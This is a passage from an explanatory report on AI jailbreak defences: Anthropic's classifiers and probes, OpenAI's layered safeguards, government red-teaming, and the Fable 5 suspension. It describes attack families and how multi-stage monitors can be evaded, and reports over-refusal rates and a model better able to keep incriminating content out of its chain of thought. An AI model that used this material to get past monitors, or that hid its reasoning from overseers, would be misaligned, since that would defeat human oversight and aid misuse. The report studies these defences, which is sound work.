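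All four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even those with seven answers spent at least three more hours on the eighth. On average, passing answers scored about 70 per cent as high on the grader's checklist as an unguarded model's answers. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, so their scores might have been higher had they continued.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. The grader told participants when an answer was good enough, and they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback to pass the sixth question. A weapon maker would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated persistent attackers and patched the weaknesses. However, the classifiers it later deployed were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they may have been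 easier to beat.

Anthropic's plan for dealing with real jailbreaks relies on repairing the classifier quickly. In one test, Anthropic took the earlier half of the attacks from the private red-teaming, had a language model write variations on them and retrained the classifier. The success rate of the attacks in the later half fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, although testing and deploying it could take days. Retraining also increased over-refusal, raising the false-positive rate on difficult biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

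Getting past the classifiers does not guarantee useful help. Anthropic asked 24 novices with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the unguarded-model group did significantly better than both. The groups were small, and Anthropic cautions that other jailbreaks may weaken the model less.

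### Judging an answer together with its prompt

In the first design, neither classifier saw the whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of attack that exploited this weakness. Reconstruction attacks scatter the pieces of a request through harmless material and have the model reassemble them. Output obfuscation attacks make the model write an answer that looks harmless to anyone who has not seen the prompt.

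These disguises can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one attack and 49 per cent with another. The gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced both filters with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then keeps checking the answer in the context of that prompt as the model writes. The existing input classifier also worked well in this role, so they did not need a new training method. The exchange classifier used 50 per cent more compute than the two filters, because a larger model now checked the answers.

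To compare the designs, Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack them. It counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the separate filters and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was less than half that of the separate filters, but it rests on only two vulnerabilities. If the designs were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

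### What a second stage costs

Running a large classifier on every exchange wastes compute, because almost all exchanges are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a classifier that uses less compute first and sent only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. The first stage can raise many false alarms because it sends flagged exchanges for a closer check instead of refusing them.

If the first stage costs *c*<sub>1</sub> per exchange, the second costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, and a share *e* of exchanges goes on to the second stage, then

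average cost = *c*<sub>1</sub> + *e* × *c*<sub>2</sub>.

If *c*<sub>2</sub>, the compute used by the larger classifier, is 1 unit, the smaller classifier in the first two-stage system used about a third of a unit and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. The system therefore used an average of 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units, less than half the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77 per cent of that average, so the obvious way to save more is to reduce the compute it uses.

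A probe brings *c*<sub>1</sub> close to zero. It multiplies the numbers the model has already computed for each token by learned weights and adds the results, which takes roughly 20,000 times less computation than running even a small separate language model. Anthropic's probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it passed on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges. The average computation is then about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous figure, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

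For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55 per cent and the larger classifier at 45 per cent. The combination caught more attacks than either alone, and more than a pair of separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than those of another classifier did. As in Yang's experiment with rules and judges, adding a different kind of detector helped more than adding a second one of the same kind.

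| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large fall in cost is well established. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's cost at roughly 1 per cent of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It also reports a refusal rate of one query in 2,000, 87 per cent lower than with the original classifiers. That comparison uses the 0.38-point rise from the 2025 paper, but Anthropic's later version of the original design refused only 0.073 per cent of queries, so the new architecture itself accounts for a fall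 of about a third. The average refusal rate also comes from one model in December 2025. Anthropic filters its later model Claude Fable 5 much more strictly, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" at first got a user moved to a weaker model.

The evidence that the final system is more robust is promising but thin. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. If the system were no more robust than the separate filters, a result this good would still occur about 15 per cent of the time. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. No attack yielded answers to all eight questions, so Anthropic reports no universal jailbreak. But the one vulnerability yielded answers to at least six, which would count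 as universal on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

### Where the defence can fail

An attack gets through Anthropic's two-stage system if either stage misses it, because the larger classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe flags. In an ordinary stack of filters, an attack has to get past every filter. If the probe flagged 98 per cent of attacks and the larger classifier caught 95 per cent of those, the system would stop about 93 per cent, fewer than the larger classifier would catch alone if it did equally well on all traffic. A low threshold for the probe reduces this loss but cannot eliminate it.

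Anthropic argues that probes are hard to fool because attackers can manipulate a model's answers more easily than its internal activity. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment is a reason for caution, since their automated search moved every attack prompt into the range that a probe classified as harmless. Their target was a small open model, though, and an ordinary customer attacking Claude cannot see the probe's score.

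The two stages may also miss the same attacks. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples from the same process, and in its experiments another constitutional classifier labelled the probe's training data. An omission from the constitution, or a mistake by that classifier, could therefore affect both stages. Their scores are less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, but not independent.

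The classifiers in both papers protect only against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although Anthropic has since added cyber classifiers for Fable 5. In his December 2025 talk, Davies reported that AISI needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes to get other harmful content. This suggests that a model can be strongly protected in one domain and barely protected in another.

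Anthropic has added a broader layer that detects misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after it responds, naming any type of harm and its priority for human review. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. That rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the two-stage system refused, so the method is better suited to choosing conversations for review than to blocking them. It has been in use since June 2026 and has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But Claude assesses its own conversations, so a jailbreak that misleads it into answering could also mislead its assessment.

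### What outside testers found

Anthropic designed, ran and graded most of these tests itself, even when outsiders carried out the attacks. Government testers provide a partial check. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work before and after deployment with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their teams found several universal jailbreaks, using ciphers, fragmented requests and automated refinement. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one of them, because patching that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness in place.

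These testers had unguarded models to practise on, internal documents and direct access to the classifiers' scores. An ordinary attacker has none of this, so the teams' success does not show how long one would take to succeed, but it does show that a bounty programme can miss serious flaws. In the public campaign against the first two-stage system, nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, however, that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

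UK AISI has since developed what it believes is the first fully automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers. The attack uses only information about whether the system blocked an input, so it does not require the special access that the government teams had earlier. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but it reports that finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier.

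## OpenAI's safeguards from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) is the fullest public account of a layered defence around a commercial model. A system card is a developer's description of a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. This one covers three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a cheaper one; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI rated all three "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. A model rated High in cybersecurity could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. None of the three reached the next level, Critical. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered the models only to a small group of trusted partners.

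### How the GPT-5.6 stack works

As the first layer, OpenAI trains the models to refuse forbidden biological, chemical and cyber requests, and includes jailbreaks in that training. In biology, it keeps this work separate from the training of its classifiers and offline review systems, so that the models and these systems are less likely to make the same errors.

The next safeguard, used only on Sol and Terra, is a set of activation classifiers, which are internal monitors like Anthropic's probe. If they find signs that harmful text is coming, the system stops sending the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm therefore usually causes only a short delay. OpenAI reserves this system for higher-risk uses.

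Every conversation also goes through a two-stage monitor, built on the same principle as Anthropic's. In the first stage, fast classifiers check whether the text concerns a protected subject. If any classifier flags the text, it goes to the second stage, a language model trained to reason about OpenAI's policy. This model identifies which policy category, if any, an answer falls under, and blocks the answer if the category is high-risk.

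The monitor blocks some dual-use help, meaning help with both legitimate and harmful applications, that the model's training would allow. For example, it can prevent ordinary customers from getting help with troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus or combining several software flaws into one working attack.

The last layer acts on accounts. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for closer automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI can then add monitoring, switch the account to stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for trusted access, cut off access to the most advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or ban the account. OpenAI calls this a coarse tool because a security researcher who repeatedly tests exploits can look much like an attacker.

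### Weaker refusals, stronger monitoring

OpenAI tests the trained model separately from the monitors. The table gives its biology results, along with figures from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for the model that followed in September. Higher is better in every row.

| Biology prompts | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe risk: safe answers | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
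| Dual use: safe answers | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless: not refused | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers to 5.7 per cent of the most dangerous prompts, up from 4.2 per cent for GPT-5.5, while its refusals of harmless prompts fell from 8.3 to 1.1 per cent. OpenAI calls the change in safety a slight regression. Sol also did about as well as GPT-5.5 when simulated attackers tried over several turns to jailbreak the model without its outer safeguards. According to OpenAI's update card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), the same was true of the updated Sol and Luna, released in August with the same safeguards. Any large gain in GPT-5.6's resistance to jailbreaks must therefore have come from the layers around the model.

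OpenAI measures the two-stage monitor by its recall, the share of high-risk items that it flags.

| Domain | Overall | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

The test items were deliberately hard, including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that had not appeared in real use. The monitor would probably miss a smaller share of ordinary harmful requests than these figures suggest, but attackers have good reason to send hard cases. OpenAI gives no matching false-positive rate, so readers cannot tell how often the monitor blocked harmless conversations at this recall.

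OpenAI does not explain how the three columns relate. If "overall" means that the monitor flagged the prompt, the answer or both, the table shows how far the two checks overlap. In cybersecurity, the monitor missed 25.1 per cent of prompts and 20.2 per cent of answers. If those misses were independent, 5.1 per cent of cases would have got past both checks, but 19.4 per cent did. The correlation between the misses is about 0.8 by Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula. Checking the prompt as well as the answer raised the share of cases caught by less than one percentage point. In biology, the correlation is about 0.4, and the second check helped considerably more.

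The overlap between the model's failures and the monitor's matters more, and OpenAI has not published it. Suppose the model gives an unsafe answer to 5.7 per cent of severe biology prompts and the monitor misses 5.2 per cent of such cases. If the failures are independent, about 0.3 per cent of prompts get an unsafe answer past both layers. If they overlap as much as possible, the figure is 5.2 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different test sets, but it shows that the combined protection depends heavily on whether separate training makes the layers fail on different requests. If it does, the slightly weaker refusals were worth accepting in exchange for far fewer refusals of harmless biology questions.

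### What 700,000 hours of automated attacks found

Before release, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. The methods included mathematical optimisation of prompts, extended search against the finished system, and reinforcement learning, in which an attacking program learns from its successes.

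OpenAI measured how dangerous a jailbreak was by applying it to CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of tool calls (steps in which the model runs a program or command). This test is more demanding than asking a grader whether an answer looks harmful, because the model has to complete the task.

| Setting for GPT-5.6 Sol | CyberGym tasks completed |
|---|---:|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
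| Best universal jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| The same jailbreak, initial safeguards on | 10.0% |
| The same jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak reduced the model's ability only slightly, whereas the disguises in Anthropic's tests sharply reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions. OpenAI's initial safeguards stopped most of the tasks that the jailbroken model could have completed, but let through about one in eight.

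The final result of zero is evidence that OpenAI fixed the weakness this attack used, but much weaker evidence about future attacks, because OpenAI already had the jailbreak when it designed the fixes. A better test would let the automated search adapt to the repaired system and then report its best result again.

Four private red-teaming companies also attacked the system, starting on 3 June 2026. OpenAI gave them special access that showed the classifiers' decisions in real time and the reasoning monitor's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before reaching a verdict. The companies looked for universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI first screened on a few examples and then ran on longer cyber tasks. OpenAI says that by launch it had dealt with everything they found.

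### AISI's jailbreaks and the access behind them

AISI tested the safeguards in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and trying again after OpenAI changed the safeguards. In every round up to launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. AISI often needed only hours to find one, and the jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of offensive hacking. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

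AISI had taken six hours to find a universal cyber jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5. The phrase "often within hours" is too vague to show whether the new layers made AISI's job harder. The two results show that a skilled team could still find universal jailbreaks after OpenAI added activation classifiers and ran a very large automated search. Automated search and expert attackers evidently find different jailbreaks, so GPU-hours are a poor measure of how thoroughly a developer has tested its safeguards.

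AISI had grey-box access, meaning that it could see part of the system's inner workings. It had the exact wording of the policy, the classifiers' decisions in real time and the reasoning monitor's chain of thought. After a failed attempt, it could see which layer had blocked it and why, then change only that part of the attack. An ordinary customer sees only a refusal or a broken-off answer and has to guess which layer caused it. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to hide which layer blocked a request so that attackers can't refine their attacks in this way.

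The access therefore makes the result a less reliable estimate of how long an attack would take. A criminal group without it would probably need much longer than a few hours and might lose several accounts. FAR.AI searched 1,500 static attacks without such access and found no universal jailbreak for Sol.

The testers' grey-box access, which let them see the monitor's reasoning, does little to weaken the finding that the jailbreaks existed. Such access helps a tester find a weakness quickly, but someone who bought or copied the finished prompt could use it without seeing that reasoning. An outsider might also find the same jailbreak without the access, though more slowly. AISI has built an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers that relies only on whether a request was blocked, so grey-box access is not always necessary.

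Generous access makes a test more useful to a developer because a team with only a few weeks can find weaknesses that determined attackers might take months to reach. If AISI had found nothing with this much access, that would have been strong evidence that the safeguards were robust. Instead, AISI repeatedly succeeded, which is good evidence that OpenAI was blocking individual attacks faster than it was removing their common causes.

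The published finding is only about cybersecurity, where the monitor's recall was also lower. The card reports no comparable AISI test for biology.

### Does every turn need a new jailbreak?

OpenAI argues that its defence can work even if some jailbreak attempts succeed, because serious cyber misuse takes dozens or hundreds of turns, as the model tries something, reads the result and tries again. If each turn needs its own jailbreak, OpenAI says, the model performs worse and the effort required of the attacker rises exponentially. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that work on only one task.

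Let *q* be the chance that a single turn gets past the safeguards. If the turns are independent and one block ends the attack, then

P(completing *n* turns) = *q*<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a safeguard stops only one turn in 20 (*q* = 0.95), an attack of 100 turns (*n* = 100) would have a 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent, chance of finishing. An attacker would have to start about 170 times, on average, to finish once.

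That calculation assumes that a block ends the attack. An attacker who can reword the blocked turn and continue needs an average of only *n*/*q* attempts, or about 105 for 100 turns. The number of attempts then grows in proportion to the length of the task, not exponentially. Account enforcement could restore OpenAI's argument, because the five or so blocked attempts might trigger a review or a ban. The per-turn argument therefore depends heavily on account enforcement, which attackers can try to evade by using several accounts.

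The calculation also assumes that every turn asks for something forbidden. Much of a cyberattack consists of reading code, running ordinary programs and fixing errors, as legitimate programmers also do. If only ten of the 100 turns risk a block, the chance of completing them all is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recognises the related danger that a user could combine permissible steps from several sessions, accounts or products into something harmful.

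A universal jailbreak undermines the calculation more directly, because the turns are no longer independent. A technique that has got past the monitor once will probably do so again on the next turn. In the extreme case, a jailbreak has a 95 per cent chance of working for the whole task and otherwise fails from the start. The success rate per turn is still 95 per cent, but the 100-turn attack now also succeeds 95 per cent of the time, which is 160 times as often as if the turns were independent.

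OpenAI's CyberGym result lies between these cases. If each turn had independently had a 95 per cent chance of passing, the jailbreak would have completed almost none of the tasks that took hundreds of tool calls. It completed 10 per cent, so either its turns passed at a rate well above 95 per cent or its failures were clustered in particular tasks. AISI's jailbreaks, which sustained long tasks, are a more serious counterexample.

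The argument is still a fair reason to give narrow jailbreaks a lower priority in cybersecurity. It doesn't apply to universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI implicitly accepts by making them its main target. OpenAI reasons similarly about biology, where it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with laboratory problems, so frequent refusals and bans would seriously hinder them. As in cybersecurity, the size of this benefit depends on whether one jailbreak technique keeps working from question to question.

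### GPT-6 Astra and the refusal layer

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model to receive the company's Critical rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI gave it that rating because, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. A jailbreak of Astra could therefore do more damage than the same jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the safeguards had to improve just to keep the risk at the same level.

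OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, that it had concentrated on the system around the model for GPT-5.6 and on the model itself for Astra. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-6 Astra card gives results for other subjects, and for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which followed later in September. All the figures are refusal rates for the models alone, without monitors.

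| Jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

These comparisons exaggerate the progress. The prompts are static, and OpenAI had attacking models write them to beat earlier GPT models. A newer model could do better simply because its weaknesses are different. GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe answers to 94.3 per cent of OpenAI's standard severe biology prompts, so its refusal rate of 10.3 per cent on these adversarial prompts mostly reflects how they were written.

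Because OpenAI trains against automated attackers, there was also a risk that Astra had learned to recognise their style. To check, OpenAI took half the prompts in each set from an attacker it had kept out of training. Even if all of Astra's cyber failures came from that half, Astra would have refused 83 per cent of those prompts, so some of the improvement must extend beyond the attacks it trained on.

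A multi-turn test with adaptive attackers provides better evidence. OpenAI says these attackers were quite different from the ones used in training, and Astra still did better than earlier models. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt within a given budget, which is much harder than achieving a good average. A model that independently resisted 91.5 per cent of attempts would resist ten in a row only 41 per cent of the time. Astra's refusals are a stronger first layer than those of earlier models, but without other safeguards they would not stop a persistent attacker for long.

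OpenAI also made refusals depend on the account. It can switch Astra to a more cautious refusal boundary for users it judges to be higher-risk. Under this setting, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests that it allows under the standard one. The monitors also process more context for those users, which could help detect a project spread over several conversations. This makes repeated probing harder without making the model stricter for everyone, but it works only if OpenAI identifies the right accounts.

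In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the model with its safeguards on refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. GPT-6 Luna's results show more clearly why refusal rates alone can be misleading. Luna scored higher than the more capable GPT-6 Sol on the cyber jailbreaks, but OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

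OpenAI's red-teamers also attacked the complete Astra system. Jailbreaks known from earlier tests no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards exploiting known browser flaws, and neither did systematic variations on them. A search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added fixes. One part of the automated work used about 200,000 GPU-hours. That figure includes only the target model's computation, so it doesn't show that OpenAI tested Astra less than GPT-5.6.

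Four private companies found no jailbreak that both unlocked forbidden behaviour and preserved the model's ability. This is a better result than for GPT-5.6, but testers may not have had the same access to both models. OpenAI says the companies could see blocking decisions at different stages, but does not say whether they could read the monitor's chain of thought, as testers of GPT-5.6 could. Its account of Astra's red-teaming also does not include a test of the safeguards by AISI, which broke GPT-5.6 in every round. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much more robust the whole system became.

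Astra could be harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In one test with chains of thought of similar length, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, against 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave had recommended monitoring partly because FAR.AI found it very hard to stop a jailbroken model from writing down what it was about to do. OpenAI's tests concerned a model hiding its own misconduct, but a jailbreak might exploit the same ability. If so, monitors that also examine the model's actions would become more important.

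### Trusted access for defenders

People who defend computer networks often need to do what attackers do, such as building a small exploit to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI therefore keeps its default safeguards strict and relaxes some of them for people and organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked.

OpenAI runs separate programmes for biology and cybersecurity. Trusted Access for Biology Research is for vetted institutions, and OpenAI reviews how they intend to use the model. Trusted Access for Cyber also admits individuals, who must verify their identity and turn on extra account security. Neither programme removes monitoring or permits the most dangerous kinds of help.

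Results for Daybreak Blue, a tier of the cyber programme, show how much the default safeguards block. Each figure is the share of tasks the system completed.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, default | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Building a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

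The models could do most of this work, so the low default scores come mainly from the safeguards. Some of the work would be legitimate, so the scores also roughly indicate how much strict cyber protection hinders defenders who lack trusted access. Before launch, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended and might interrupt even work with no obvious connection to security.

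Daybreak Blue lifts only some restrictions. With it, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* describes a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers to selected security teams and partners. OpenAI accepts connections to its high-risk tools, a tier called Daybreak Red, only from approved internet addresses.

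Trusted access reduces over-refusal without loosening the safeguards for everyone, but it moves some of the risk from the filter to the identity check. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts as a threat, and its requirements for account security and approved addresses are sensible responses. It has published recall figures for the monitor, but not how often its identity checks admit the wrong person.

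### GPT-6.2's regression

OpenAI's next broad release, GPT-6.2, shows that jailbreak resistance can fall as well as rise. OpenAI first held back an intermediate model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) gives this decision as an example of what the company does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 17 November 2026, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which are both rated Critical in cybersecurity.

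The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reproduces the card's main safety findings. OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly but considers the problem only partly mitigated. The summary he quotes gives no figures for the regressions or the effect of the adjustment.

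Moving the refusal boundary so that the model refuses a wider range of high-risk requests is a quick repair, and it will stop some jailbreaks that used to get borderline requests accepted. An attack that keeps the model from recognising a request as high-risk could still work, because the new boundary would not apply. The model would also tend to refuse more legitimate requests. OpenAI would need to publish both jailbreak and over-refusal rates, before and after the adjustment, to show whether it restored the lost resistance without refusing too many legitimate requests.

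GPT-6.2 did improve against a different kind of attack. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes attempts to extract a model's hidden chain of thought, which a rival could use to train a copy without the same safeguards. In a test with adaptive automated attackers, the average success rate fell from 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. The test did not directly measure whether GPT-6.2 will help with a cyberattack. Protecting the chain of thought could still make jailbreaks somewhat harder to find, since OpenAI's own red-teamers benefited from reading it when they searched for weaknesses in GPT-6 Astra.

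## Claude Fable 5: a reported jailbreak, a government order and a wider safety margin

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, three days after releasing it because of a single reported jailbreak. The model later withstood FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether the reported jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests, and it resolved the dispute by making them block even more harmless requests.

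### The release

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic split the release because the model is skilled at hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write a program that exploits a known flaw in the core of Windows.

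Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The rate varied widely between users, because Anthropic initially sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus.

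According to Understanding AI, Anthropic had planned to hide one of its restrictions, which would give subtly worse answers to people who appeared to be developing advanced language models. Critics objected that nobody could trust or fairly test a model that did this, and the next day Anthropic switched to a visible fallback.

Before release, a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. An outside partner also sent Fable 5 harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. Anthropic still warned that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them at scale. It also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to help with detection.

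### The Amazon report and the order

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is also said to have discussed the issue with US officials as part of a broader concern about the most capable models.

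On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The directive had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

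### What each side said about it

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public, and that other models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence.

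In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A source familiar with the calls said the company had dismissed the government's first concerns, and several sources said officials had made clear beforehand that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. A source close to Anthropic said the government gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source added that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Relations between the company and the government were already poor because the Pentagon had earlier named Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

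Officials also made a much more serious technical claim, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If that was true, the jailbreak was not narrow, and Fable 5's main protection had failed within days. The officials offered no test results to support this, and Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government.

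Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it.

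The comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the technique was narrow. A method that gets a model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones. Testing this would require trying the method on software whose flaws only Mythos can detect. Neither Anthropic's posts nor the officials' account describes such a test, so the central factual dispute remains open.

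Outside reaction mostly favoured Anthropic. Willison (2026) called the order "nuts" the day after it came out. Infosecurity Magazine reported on 15 June that cybersecurity experts were urging the government to lift the ban, and later covered the models' return in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Willison and the experts reacted before Anthropic published its comparison. Their reactions show that the order looked disproportionate to people in the field, but they don't establish what the jailbreak could do.

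### How a safety margin works

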